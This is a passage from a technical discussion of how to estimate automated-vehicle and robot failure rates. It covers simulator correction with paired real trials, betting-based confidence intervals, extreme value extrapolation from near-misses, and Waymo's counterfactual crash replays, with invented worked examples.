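Developers might reply that covering every type at least finds faults faster than random driving. Zhao and colleagues examined this with a simple model. A car has one fault, which causes a failure in a share q of real scenarios. Testers run t tests and, if the fault shows itself, repair it completely. In mile-based testing, where the scenarios come up as often as they do in real use, the failure rate to expect afterwards is

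q × (1 − q)^t

In scenario-based testing, the testers divide the ODD into n types and run the same number of tests on each. If the fault lies within one type, and each test of that type has a chance d of revealing it, the expected rate is

q × (1 − d)^(t/n)

In this invented example, q is 1 in a million and the testers can run 10,000 tests, either chosen at random or split into 100 tests on each of 100 types.

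| | Fault in a rare type | Fault in a common type |
|---|---|---|
| Type's share of real use | 0.01% | 20% |
| Chance that one test of this type reveals the fault | 1% | 0.0005% |
| Chance of finding the fault by mile-based testing | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of finding it by scenario-based testing | 63% | 0.05% |

Scenario-based testing is better when the scenario type with the fault makes up less than 1/n of real use, here 1%, because that type then gets more tests than it would on the road. Mile-based testing is better when the type is more common. If the fault is spread evenly over all types, scenario-based testing is better only if its tests are more likely than a random scenario to trigger the fault. Since nobody knows beforehand where the faults are, neither method is always better.

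The model is simplified. Real cars have many faults, repairs can fail or introduce new ones, and testers would not give every type the same number of tests. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a deliberate search for hard cases must make the car safer sooner. Zhao and colleagues add a historical example from large IBM software systems, in which over 60% of the faults were of a kind that each caused a failure once in 5,000 years of use on average. Repairing twenty of those faults prevents one failure every 250 years. Repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents fifty times as many, and ordinary operation is likely to reveal it.

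### Comparing the simulated rate with the road

Weights and stages reduce sampling noise, but the developer still has to find out whether the simulator produces the right rate. For this, Zhao and colleagues propose a measure called risk estimation fidelity. The developer estimates the probability of failure per scenario twice in the same way, once from real runs and once from simulated ones. The simulator meets the standard if

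P(|simulated estimate − real estimate| < ε) > 1 − α

ε is the difference the developer will tolerate, and 1 − α is the confidence required. Developers who miss the target should first add simulated runs. If that stops helping, they should improve the simulator. If that also fails, they should report the smallest ε the simulator achieves.

In their worked example, a failure is a near-miss, ε is 2 percentage points and the required confidence is 95%. The first comparison, from an earlier section, had 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios.

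| Step | Simulated near-misses | Probability of a difference below 2 points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 45 in 2,000 (2.25%) | 83% | Not met |
| More simulated runs | 102 in 4,000 (2.55%) | 91% | Not met |
| Improved simulator | 58 in 2,000 (2.9%) | Just over 95% | Met |

The second step helped less than it seems to. About 86% of the statistical uncertainty in the first comparison came from the 500 road runs, and extra simulation does not reduce that part. Most of the improvement came because the simulated rate happened to rise towards the real one. If the simulated rate had stayed at 2.25%, the probability would have reached only 84%.

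After the simulator has met the standard, the developer in the example makes 50,000 more runs and finds a near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%. That narrow range applies only to the rate in simulation. The 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with a rate from about 1.8% to 5%, and the standard allows the simulated and road rates to differ by up to 2 percentage points.

The measure is useful because it quantifies how far the simulated and real rates may differ, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge three gaps. The two estimates can be close even when the simulated failures differ in kind from the real ones. The tolerance is the same in both directions, although underestimating the risk is worse. And a small road sample may happen to be wrong in the same way as the simulator, so they treat a failed comparison as good evidence of a problem but a successful one as insufficient reason to trust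 the simulator. A developer also needs evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models and how it was built. Zhao and colleagues leave the method for combining this evidence with the comparison to future work.

A match between simulated and road results is especially weak evidence of a simulator's accuracy for crashes, because crashes are rare. At 2 crashes per million scenarios, 500 road scenarios and 2,000 simulated ones would almost certainly contain none. Both estimated crash rates would then be zero, as they would be even if crashes were impossible in the simulator.

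## Correcting simulated results with a few real trials

A developer whose simulator gives the wrong failure rate can correct the result without changing the simulator. The developer runs a few scenarios both in simulation and in the real world, measures the simulator's average error, and subtracts it from the simulated failure rate. This works well for common failures and badly for rare ones.

### Subtracting the average error

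Suppose a developer wants to know how often a robot arm succeeds in putting a box on a shelf. The arm succeeds in 85% of 1,000 simulated attempts. The developer also picks 50 combinations of box and starting position at random and does a matched run for each.

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 34 | 8 |
| Simulated failure | 1 | 7 |

In these paired trials the simulated arm succeeded 42 times (84%) and the real arm 35 times (70%), so the simulator overestimated the success rate by 14 points. Subtracting 14 points from 85% gives a corrected estimate of 71%.

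Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave this kind of correction its current name and general form. They wanted scientists to be able to use cheap machine-learning predictions alongside a few careful measurements, though the formula for averages is an old one from survey statistics. Here a simulated run serves as the prediction. With N simulated runs and n paired trials,

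estimate = average of the N simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the n pairs

On average, the first term equals the simulator's success rate and the second equals the real rate minus the simulator's rate. Adding them cancels the simulator's rate, however wrong it is, and leaves the real rate.

The two terms come from separate runs, so their variances add:

variance = var(real − simulated) / n + var(simulated) / N

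In the example, the difference is −1 in eight pairs, +1 in one and 0 in the other 41, so its variance is 9/50 − 0.14², or 0.160. The variance of a simulated result is 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.128. The standard error of the corrected estimate is the square root of 0.160/50 + 0.128/1,000, or 5.8 percentage points, compared with 6.5 points from the real trials alone. Without the simulator, the developer would need 63 real trials to get down to 5.8 points, about 13 more than the 50 in the example.

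The thousand simulated runs improve the estimate only modestly, and more would hardly help, because about 96% of the variance comes from the 50 pairs. Even with unlimited simulation, the standard error would fall only to 5.7 points.

### Why the simulator has to predict individual trials

The corrected estimate is more precise than the real trials alone only if the difference between real and simulated results varies less than the real results do. Suppose a second simulator has exactly the right success rate, 70%, and so no bias, but its failures are unrelated to which boxes the real arm drops. The simulated and real results would disagree in 42% of pairs, and the standard error would be 9.3 points, much larger than with the real trials alone. The first simulator is more useful despite its 14-point bias, because seven of its eight failures in the paired trials were boxes that the real arm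 also failed to place.

Developers can limit the damage by giving the simulator less weight. The method of control variates multiplies the simulated results by a weight, in both terms of the estimate. A weight of zero ignores the simulator and a weight of one gives the formula above. With the best weight,

variance = var(real) / n × (1 − ρ² × N / (N + n))

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. In the robot example ρ is 0.55 and the best weight about 0.65. The standard error falls to 5.5 points, which makes the simulator worth 20 extra trials instead of 13. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) turns this into a rule of thumb: the number of real trials needed falls by about the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain, which is ρ² here. A simulator that explains half of the variation roughly halves the real testing.

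However, the developer has to estimate the best weight from the same few pairs, which can make the result less accurate. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed results from n pairs, the correlation has to exceed 1/√(n − 2) before the tuned method does better than the real trials alone. This minimum is 0.14 with 50 pairs and 0.24 with 20. The usual confidence interval for the tuned method is also always narrower than the one from real data alone, even when the estimate is less accurate. On a set of protein data, with 20 labelled examples and a correlation of 0.81, such intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Using each half of the pairs to set the weight for the other half makes the estimate unbiased, but raises the minimum correlation to 0.21 for 50 pairs.

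### Savings on a real robot arm

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tried prediction-powered inference on a Franka arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. Their method, SureSim, uses confidence intervals that are valid for small samples. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photo. One policy had learned only to pick up a tomato, from 200 demonstrations, and they tested it on other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot model, which they trained further on seven objects. They scored each attempt from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success.

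Each test used 60 paired trials, plus up to 700 further simulations for the first policy and over 2,100 for the second.

| Test | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy with other objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | −0.05 | None |

In the first test, the average width of the 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. Under the rule of thumb, a correlation of 0.72 would cut the number of real trials needed by about half. SureSim probably fell short of that partly because it gives the simulator full weight.

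The last two rows come from the same arm, policy and simulator. The simulator predicted that the fourth starting position was difficult, but once the researchers left that position out, it could not predict which of the remaining trials would go badly. This is discouraging for safety testing, because a nearly ready system also has few failures left to predict.

To reduce the effect of chance differences between runs, the team averaged 20 simulated runs with slightly shifted starts for each real run and gave the real and simulated policies the same random seed.

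A hedged variant, SureSim-UB, protects against a useless simulator. It calculates the SureSim interval at 92.5% confidence and the interval from real trials alone at 97.5%. The two intervals both contain the true value in at least 90% of cases, so their overlap is a valid 90% interval. However, each interval is a little wider than it would be at 90%.

The guarantee, however, assumes that the pairs and the extra simulations use objects from the same population, but the extra simulated objects came from public collections. If those objects were 5 points easier to grasp in simulation than the toy kitchen items, the estimate would be 5 points too high, and the interval would not reflect the error. Badithela and colleagues accepted this compromise because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a benchmark for fine manipulation, avoids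 the problem in principle by drawing all its environments from one population and choosing at random which ones to run on the real robot.

### Control variates for driving tests

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, applied control variates to real drives at NVIDIA to estimate how close the car came, on average, to another vehicle. They rebuilt the scenes of 138 drives through intersections from recordings and ran the same driving policy in each reconstruction. They then added 781 simulated runs without a real counterpart. Real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, and the variance of the estimated average was 83% lower than with the 138 real drives alone. Matching that precision without simulation would have taken 807 real drives.

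More simulation would have helped here, unlike with the robot arm, because the correlation was so high that nearly all the remaining variance came from having only 781 extra simulated runs.

The result is less impressive as safety evidence. The same policy in the same scene will usually stay close to its recorded route, where a reconstruction is most accurate. The average closest distance was around 10 metres, and one encounter at 10 centimetres would barely change it. Luo and colleagues write that a method for estimating averages may miss safety-critical behaviour. On a four-legged robot, where the correlation was only 0.07, the variance fell by 0.3%. Training a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the robot's commands raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only 6% because 50 of the 200 pairs were used to train the model.

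Real trials can't always be paired with simulated ones. In a block-stacking test, researchers would need a motion-tracking system to reproduce the exact positions of the real blocks in simulation. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) instead trained a network to predict success from the first camera image, using 5,000 simulated attempts and then 100 real ones. The network's predictions replace the simulator's results in the formula. They are averaged over 200 photos of real block arrangements that the robot never attempted, then corrected using the 100 real attempts, each predicted by a version of the network that had not trained on it. The resulting estimate had lower variance than one from the 100 real attempts alone. In a driving test, the same approach used results from five earlier versions of a policy and reduced the variance by 38.4%, though simulated driving stood in for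 real driving.

Control variates can also make accelerated tests less noisy. Yang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, adjusted each test result by regression on the most critical variables of an overtaking scenario, which sped up the evaluation by a further factor of about 30. This makes the estimate more precise but does not correct errors in how the simulator models overtaking.

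### Intervals that stay valid whenever testing stops

Robot trials are slow, so testers look at the results as they come in and are tempted to stop once the interval looks good. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only if they chose the number of trials beforehand, because otherwise they are more likely to stop when chance has made the results look good.

Betting-based intervals solve this by testing every possible success rate with an imaginary gambler. Take the claim that the arm succeeds 90% of the time. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim before each trial. After each result,

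new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × (result − claimed rate))

where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the claim is true, the gambler neither gains nor loses on average, whatever the stake. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then says that the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore discard any claimed rate against which the gambler's wealth has reached 20. The rates that remain form a 95% interval, and the guarantee covers all stopping times at once.

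The tester uses the simulator only to choose the stake. Suppose it predicts a success rate of 70%. A common approximation to the Kelly criterion, a rule for making wealth grow fast, then gives a stake of −0.8 against the 90% claim. Each success multiplies the wealth by 0.92 and each failure by 1.72. The 50 real trials above had 35 successes and 15 failures, so the wealth would grow to about 180 times its starting value, and the tester would reject the 90% claim.

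If the simulator wrongly predicts 95%, the stake becomes +1 and each failure cuts the gambler's wealth to a tenth. The gambler loses nearly everything, so the 90% claim stays in the interval. The bad simulator has made the interval wider, but the interval is still valid. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, prove that this validity holds for any set of simulators, provided that the tester fixes each stake before seeing the result and the real trials are independent draws from the same conditions. Changing the software halfway through the trials breaks the second condition.

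Their longer paper, *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026), uses many simulators at once and gives more weight to those that have best predicted the real results so far. It doesn't need paired trials, because each simulator only has to supply an average and a variance. Across synthetic data and tests on a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a wheeled robot with an arm, its intervals were 52% narrower on average than those of nine other methods. They were 32% narrower with 30 trials or fewer, and 10% narrower with ten or fewer.

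These figures are weak evidence of the value of physics simulation. For the four-legged and wheeled robots, the researchers replayed recorded results for which no matching simulator existed. The "simulators" were a range of made-up probability distributions, so the gain came from having a good spread of starting guesses. The comparison also included some methods known to give loose intervals. A deliberately biased set of simulators still narrowed the intervals by 23% on average, but with a spread of 60 percentage points either way, so it presumably did worse than some alternatives in some tests.

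This line of work began with *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026), which weighted the real results by the size of each bet. It gave a single estimate with no interval, so it could not support a claim at a stated confidence. Developers who do have pairs can combine the two approaches, because *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) extended prediction-powered inference to intervals that stay valid no matter when testing stops.

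### When no paired trial contains a failure

The robot arm fails often enough for 50 trials to show how it differs from its simulation, but a system that is nearly safe enough to deploy fails too rarely for that. Suppose a robotaxi developer simulates 100,000 encounters with pedestrians, 10 of which end in a collision, and completes 60 paired track runs, none of which ends in a collision in simulation or in reality. Every paired difference is zero, so the correction and its estimated variance are also zero. The ordinary 95% interval for the collision rate is then 0.01%, plus or minus 0.006 percentage points, and reflects only the noise in the simulated runs.

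But 60 agreements are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 4.9%, as the calculation for matched runs showed. If the real car hit the pedestrian in 1% of encounters, for a reason missing from the simulator, there would still be a 55% chance of no collisions in the 60 track runs. The developer would then report an upper limit of 0.016% when the true collision rate is about 60 times higher.

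Intervals for bounded outcomes avoid this false precision. They assume only that each result lies in a known range, such as −1 to 1 for a difference between two verdicts, so they always allow for a bad result that has not happened yet. After 60 pairs of verdicts that all agree, the simplest method, based on Hoeffding's inequality, would put the correction at zero plus or minus 35 percentage points. SureSim uses a betting method, which gives much narrower intervals.

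Even betting has a limit, which follows from the wealth formula. A gambler who must never go into debt can multiply their wealth by at most 1/(1 − p) after a trial without a failure, where p is the claimed failure rate. After n such trials the wealth is at most 1/(1 − p)^n, and it reaches 20 only if

(1 − p)^n ≤ 5%

This is the same formula as for miles driven without a death. With 60 trials, no stake can rule out a failure rate below 4.9%, however good the simulator is. The same limit applies when the paired differences are all zero. A developer who uses a valid interval therefore can't claim 0.016% without more evidence.

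Pairing also helps less when failures are rare. The variance of the real results is then almost equal to the failure rate, and the variance of the differences between paired real and simulated results is almost equal to the rate at which they disagree. The basic correction therefore helps only if the simulator gives the wrong result less often than the real system fails. If the car collides in 1 of every 100,000 encounters, the simulator would have to be wrong in fewer than 1 in 100,000. A simulator that never produces a collision is wrong every time the real car collides. Its error rate then equals the collision rate, so the correction doesn't help.

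Tuning the weight relaxes this requirement. For rare failures, ρ² is roughly the share of real failures that the simulator catches, multiplied by the share of its reported failures that are real. If it catches 80% of real failures and half the failures it reports are real, ρ² is about 0.4. Estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes 10 million real encounters without a simulator and 6 million with this fairly good one.

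### Choosing which trials to run for real

Since most real trials would pass without incident, a developer may prefer to run them where the simulator predicts failures. This makes failures more common in the sample, and weights can correct for the selection, as they do when crash rates are estimated by simulation. But selecting trials this way makes them even less likely to reveal failures that the simulator does not predict.

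*Pro-Active Inference* (2026) compared ways of choosing which cases to check, using credit-card transactions in place of trials. Of 142,404 transactions, 223 (about 0.16%) were fraudulent. Several methods estimated this share by checking 2.5% of the transactions. Three of them used a model's predictions to choose which ones to check, and their nominal 95% intervals contained the true share only 63%, 65% and 82% of the time. When the transactions were chosen at random, the intervals contained it 92% of the time, whether or not the estimate also used the model's predictions.

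The likely cause is that the model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%. Samples that happened to include one of these frauds produced a higher estimate and a wider interval, while samples that missed them all produced too low an estimate and too narrow an interval. A random sample contained five or six frauds on average, whereas 60 track runs of a good robotaxi would probably contain no collision. Developers who select trials by prediction should therefore reserve a substantial share for random choice. All three methods already gave random choice half of their selection weight, and that was not enough for events this rare.

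The paired trials must represent the intended operational profile, because the correction is an average over the sample. Suppose the simulator overstates the arm's success rate by 4 percentage points for cardboard boxes and by 40 points for boxes in shiny plastic wrap, which confuses the real camera. If 10% of the boxes in the warehouse are wrapped, the right correction is 7.6 points. A developer who finds wrapped boxes interesting and uses them in half of the paired trials would subtract 22 points. Leaving them out because they are inconvenient to test would give a correction of only 4 points and overstate the arm's success rate.

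Reweighting fixes the first mistake if the developer knows the real share of each kind of box. Each wrapped box in the sample counts for 0.2 of a trial and each cardboard box for 1.8, which brings the correction back to 7.6 points. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that intervals computed this way remain valid if the weights are known and the outcome for a given kind of box is the same in the sample as in the warehouse. Reweighting can't fix the second mistake, because the sample contains no wrapped boxes.

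## Estimating crash risk from near-misses

Developers can correct a simulator only for failures that occur in real trials, and a good robotaxi may complete thousands of trials without a collision, though usually not without near-misses. If near-misses become rarer in a regular way as they get closer to a collision, a developer can measure that pattern and extrapolate it to estimate how often collisions would occur.

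### Measuring how close an encounter came

Software that searches driving records for near-misses calculates a number, called a surrogate safety measure, for every moment of an encounter and flags the encounter if the worst value crosses a limit. All the common measures can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm.

| Measure | Definition | Danger it can miss | False alarm it can raise |
|---|---|---|---|
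| Time headway | Time the car needs to reach the current position of the vehicle ahead | A stopped lorry, which gets the same value as a moving one at the same distance | Dense but steady motorway traffic |
| Time-to-collision | Gap divided by closing speed | Tailgating at equal speeds, where the value is infinite | Oncoming cars in a bend, if the software extends their paths in straight lines |
| Brake threat number | Deceleration required to avoid a collision, divided by the most the car can achieve | A slippery road, if the software assumes dry grip | A car closing on a lorry just before a planned lane change |
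| Post-encroachment time | Time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it | A car that stops just short of a pedestrian and drives on later | A planned pass close behind a cyclist |

Two situations with the same time-to-collision can be unequally dangerous, as the two closing cars in the discussion of subset simulation showed. At 50 km/h, the invented robotaxi needs a time-to-collision of at least 1.2 seconds to stop on a dry road and 2.0 seconds on a wet road, where it can brake at only 4 m/s², so 1.5 seconds is enough on the dry road but not on the wet one. The brake threat number avoids this problem because it reaches 1 when full braking would only just prevent the collision, whatever the speed.

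Time-to-collision is also defined only while two road users are on a collision course. Borsos, Farah and colleagues (2020), in *Are collision and crossing course surrogate safety indicators transferable?*, analysed two days of video from an intersection in Minsk. In 792 encounters, a vehicle turned left in front of an oncoming one, but time-to-collision could be calculated at some point in only 194. In the others, one vehicle would have cleared the crossing point before the second arrived, though a small change in speed could have caused a collision in some of them. They therefore also used T2, the expected time until the second vehicle reaches the crossing point, which could be calculated for all 792.

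Salah, Li and Wang (2026) reviewed 56 sources in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* and concluded that no single measure is valid for every kind of conflict. They also warn that a perception system can do well on standard detection tests yet produce vehicle tracks too unstable for finding near-misses. Suppose a car follows another at the same speed, 10 metres behind. If the following car's measured position jumps forward by one metre between two readings a tenth of a second apart, it seems to be closing at 10 m/s, and the software records a time-to-collision of 0.9 seconds. Smoothing the tracks removes most such errors, but any that remain end up among the most extreme values, which matter most in the next step.

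### Extending the pattern to contact

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating the probability of events more extreme than any on record. Engineers use it, for example, to decide how high a sea wall should be for the next hundred years when they have only ten years of sea-level measurements. It relies mainly on the result that, under fairly general conditions, values beyond a high enough threshold approximately follow a known family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution.

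A curve in this family has two settings. The scale determines how far beyond the threshold typical values lie, and the shape determines how quickly more extreme values become rare. The curve ends at a fixed limit if the shape is negative and has no limit otherwise.

The developer takes the lowest time-to-collision from each encounter, because a single hard-braking event would otherwise enter the data as hundreds of separate readings. The next step is to choose a threshold, say 1.5 seconds, and calculate how far each near-miss went below it. The developer then fits the scale and shape to these amounts. A near-miss becomes a collision if it goes the full 1.5 seconds beyond the threshold, so

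collision rate = near-miss rate × (1 + shape × 1.5 / scale)^(−1 / shape)

Suppose the robotaxi has 200 near-misses per million kilometres and the fitted scale is 0.4 seconds. With a shape of −0.2, the bracket equals 0.25 and the exponent is 5. About one near-miss in a thousand then becomes a collision, which gives 0.2 collisions per million kilometres. Small changes in the shape greatly change this estimate.

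| Shape | Average near-miss | Collisions per million km |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.14 s from collision | 1.8 |
| −0.2 | 1.17 s from collision | 0.2 |
| −0.3 | 1.19 s from collision | None |

The average near-miss is almost the same in all three rows. With a shape parameter of −0.3, the curve ends 0.17 seconds before contact, so the formula gives a collision rate of exactly zero. This result does not show that the robotaxi cannot crash.

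With 200 near-misses, the shape parameter has a standard error of about 0.06. Errors in the scale parameter partly offset errors in the shape parameter, but the data are compatible with anything from no collisions to more than one per million kilometres. A million kilometres without a collision would by itself limit the rate to 3 per million kilometres, so the near-misses improve the estimate only modestly at this distance. Ten times the distance would narrow the range to roughly 0.05 to 0.5 collisions per million kilometres.

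The threshold also matters, because one that is too easy to cross includes ordinary driving, which may follow a different pattern, while one that is too strict leaves few events to fit. The usual advice is to try several thresholds and look for a range over which the fitted shape hardly changes.

The Minsk recordings show how unstable crash estimates can be when near-misses are few. Borsos and colleagues first used a variant of the method that fits a related curve to the worst value from each block of data, here each encounter. They counted the 31 encounters with a time-to-collision below 3.5 seconds as near-crashes, and the fitted curve gave each one a 7.3% chance of being a collision. That would mean more than two crashes in two days, whereas the accident records contained five of this type in 11 years, although they probably omitted some minor ones. Raising the limit to 5 seconds, which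 included 100 encounters, lowered the estimate to 0.4%. Borsos and colleagues considered the threshold method's results more reasonable.

### Checks against recorded crashes

The best-known test of the method on cars is *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, 2017), from Chalmers University of Technology. The researchers applied the method to a field test in which people drove 250,000 kilometres. They compared the estimated rate of rear-end collisions with one from crash statistics and found the estimate reasonable. Without near-miss data, driving that distance without a collision could show only that the rate is below 12 collisions per million kilometres.

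The estimate depended on how the researchers fitted the curve. When they used only a few of the most extreme events, the drivers seemed significantly safer than the average driver. The researchers attributed this to the drivers' training as test drivers. That is plausible, but a method that underestimated the collision rate would have produced the same result.

The Chalmers researchers also found that the choice of closeness measure significantly affects the estimate (Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2017, *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*). A measure based on the point where a collision becomes unavoidable gave credible collision rates, but one based on the collision itself did not. This is probably because extrapolation works only if equal values of the measure mean equal danger, and the danger at a given time-to-collision varies with speed. Åsljung reports that three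 automatic methods for choosing the threshold all made plausible choices. Such methods are useful to developers who have to repeat the analysis for every software version, although methods that put more weight on the most extreme events can lead to different conclusions.

*On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, 2017) notes that the validation covered only rear-end collisions, did not examine how sensor errors affect the estimate, and used human drivers because only they had crash statistics to compare with. The validation did not show whether the method works equally well for automated vehicles.

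In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, working with the car-parts supplier Continental, reviewed ways of shortening road tests. They considered extreme value analysis very promising because it had matched traffic statistics with much less driving than ordinary tests need. But they found no established criteria for choosing the near-miss measure, and noted that users must check in each case that the data meet the theory's mathematical conditions. None of the methods they reviewed could fully replace road testing.

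More recent studies use data recorded by automated vehicles. In *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) analysed trajectories from the public Argoverse 2 dataset at 28 sites on Biscayne Boulevard in Miami. They projected each vehicle's path forward, treating the vehicle as a rectangle of its true size and allowing for steering, and calculated when it would touch another vehicle or a kerb. This avoids many false alarms in turns and covers vehicles about to leave the road.

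Their model distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk situations fairly well. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.89 for conflicts between vehicles on road segments and 0.75 for conflicts with kerbs at intersections. But these scores measure how well the model ranks situations by risk, and, as with the robot arms, a model can rank well while its estimated rates are badly wrong. The model's "crash occurrence risk" is also the probability that the time-to-collision falls below a critical value, not the probability of a crash. The scores therefore do not validate a crash rate, especially not one for the automated vehicles, because the recordings also include the traffic around them.

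*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) estimates yearly crashes at intersections from simulated near-misses. It multiplies the crash risk during the observed period by the number of such periods in a year, so a risk of one in a thousand over ten hours becomes 0.88 crashes a year. The calculation needs no crash records, but it assumes that the ten hours are typical of the whole year, including nights and rain, and that simulated drivers have near-misses as often as real ones.

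### When near-misses and crashes have different causes

All these estimates assume that a crash is a near-miss that went a little further. This is reasonable for a driver who follows too closely and brakes late, because the same habits lead to many near-misses and an occasional crash.

Extrapolating from near-misses to crashes is much less reasonable for a system that fails to see something. Suppose that a robotaxi brakes in good time for every pedestrian it detects, but once in two million kilometres it overlooks one in dark clothing and hits them at full speed. Increasingly hard braking doesn't precede such crashes, so an estimate based on near-misses leaves them out. If that estimate is 0.2 collisions per million kilometres, the true rate is 0.7, because the overlooked pedestrians add 0.5.

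Neither the car's own log nor a count of hard braking includes near-misses with pedestrians the car overlooked. To find these near-misses, the developer needs an independent second sensor system or people who review the recordings.

A developer can also get a warning by measuring how close the software came to a wrong decision, rather than how close the car came to another object. Betschinske and colleagues describe a proposal to do this for emergency braking by extrapolating from situations where the system nearly braked without cause. A developer could do the same with late recognition of pedestrians, which was suggested earlier as the ranking for subset simulation. This usually requires access to the software's internal signals, so an outside assessor could not do it alone.

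Cautious systems cause the opposite problem. A warehouse robot may stop whenever a worker comes within three metres, even if the worker is walking away. If the maker widens that zone to four metres, the robot becomes safer but makes more emergency stops, so a risk estimate based on stops would wrongly rise.

Studies of human traffic have not settled how closely near-misses and crashes are related. Borsos and colleagues cite one study in which the number of conflicts explained 70% to 77% of the variation in crashes between signal-controlled intersections, but other studies could not confirm a relationship. Li and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether surrogates, such as near-misses, are different from crashes by definition. They consider a surrogate valid if it leads to the same conclusions as crash data would, so its validity depends on the question.

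A relationship between near-misses and crashes found in human traffic may not hold for automated cars, because they have different crashes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists every contact that Waymo's cars had in 6.1 million miles around Phoenix. In all 14 actual rear-end contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, and in eight of them the Waymo car was standing still. A measure of how hard the Waymo car had to brake would have shown no danger. The cars had no contacts that involved leaving the road, hitting a fixed object or rolling over, which made up 20% of human drivers' crashes on comparable roads.

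Supporters of near-miss methods can reply that developers can check the link between near-misses and crashes for each crash type, rather than accepting or rejecting it as a whole. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) helps with this by sorting crash reports from all the ADS operators that have to file them in the United States into the same types as police-reported human crashes. The comparison shows which types need their own near-miss measure, but not whether ADSs or human drivers crash more often.

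The following invented figures compare what a fleet's near-misses predicted with what happened.

| Crash type | Predicted | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hits the robotaxi from behind | 12 | 14 |
| The robotaxi hits a pedestrian | 0.5 | 3 |
| Total | 12.5 | 17 |

If the prediction of 12.5 crashes were right, 17 or more would still occur about 13% of the time, so the total is not a clear warning sign. If the prediction of 0.5 pedestrian collisions were right, three or more would occur only 1.4% of the time, which is good evidence that something other than the recorded near-misses is causing these collisions.

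The reply works well for fairly common crashes. For deaths, a fleet may have 0.05 predicted and none recorded, so the check has almost no power to detect an error in the prediction. The estimate also covers contact of any severity, and a pattern fitted to low-speed encounters in car parks is little help in predicting fatal crashes at 70 km/h.

### Replaying what a human prevented

When companies test automated cars with a person behind the wheel, that person prevents some of the crashes that the developer wants to count. Counterfactual simulation, which replays a recorded event with one thing changed, can estimate what would have happened if the person had not taken over.

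Schwall and colleagues describe how Waymo did this for its 2019 test drives. The simulation began with the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data at the moment of the takeover, and the driving software continued from there. If the simulated car never overlapped with the recorded positions of other road users, the event counted as no contact. If it overlapped with one, the researchers replaced that road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would try to avoid a collision, and ran the event again.

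The second step prevents false alarms caused by replayed traffic that cannot react. In an example from the study, the software slows for a pedestrian on the pavement, but the operator takes over and keeps going. The recorded car behind therefore never slows, and in the replay it would run into the simulated Waymo car.

The study counted 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones, and more than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. None of the 47 events was likely to cause severe injury. In eight, an airbag deployed or would have. Five of those eight were simulated, so counting only actual contacts would have left out most of the more serious events. Waymo replayed each event with the software version the car was running at the time, because later versions had benefited from the same events and would have looked misleadingly good. The results describe Waymo's 2019 software and are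 only weak evidence about the current system.

They also depend on how others are assumed to react. Suppose the invented robotaxi brakes at 6 m/s² from 50 km/h to a stop, and a car 15 metres behind it at the same speed can brake at 7 m/s².

| Assumption about the driver behind | Result |
|---|---|
| Brakes after 1.0 s | Stops 3.4 m behind the robotaxi |
| Brakes after 1.5 s | Hits it at 25 km/h |
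| Does not brake, as in the recording | Hits it at 48 km/h |

A driver who takes longer than about 1.2 seconds to react would collide. If a third of real drivers take longer than that, the event should count as a third of a collision. Waymo's model gave a single response to each situation, so every event counted as either a collision or no collision. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened in reality and that a distracted driver could have turned other events into collisions. They suggest improving the method by assigning each event a probability of collision.

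In one of the most serious simulated events, a driver came the wrong way at night. The researchers assumed the driver was impaired or exhausted and would not react, and the simulated car hit the stationary Waymo vehicle at 29 mph. The assumption is sensible and cautious, but an analyst who assumed a normal reaction might have recorded no collision. Such assumptions also affect which takeovers a developer labels as necessary when using replays.

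### Putting the software into past fatal crashes

Developers can also simulate a past crash with their software in place of a human driver. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started from 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An engineering firm reconstructed how the vehicles had moved in 72 of them, without knowing what the reconstructions were for. Waymo then replaced each suitable driver with its software, which gave 91 simulations.

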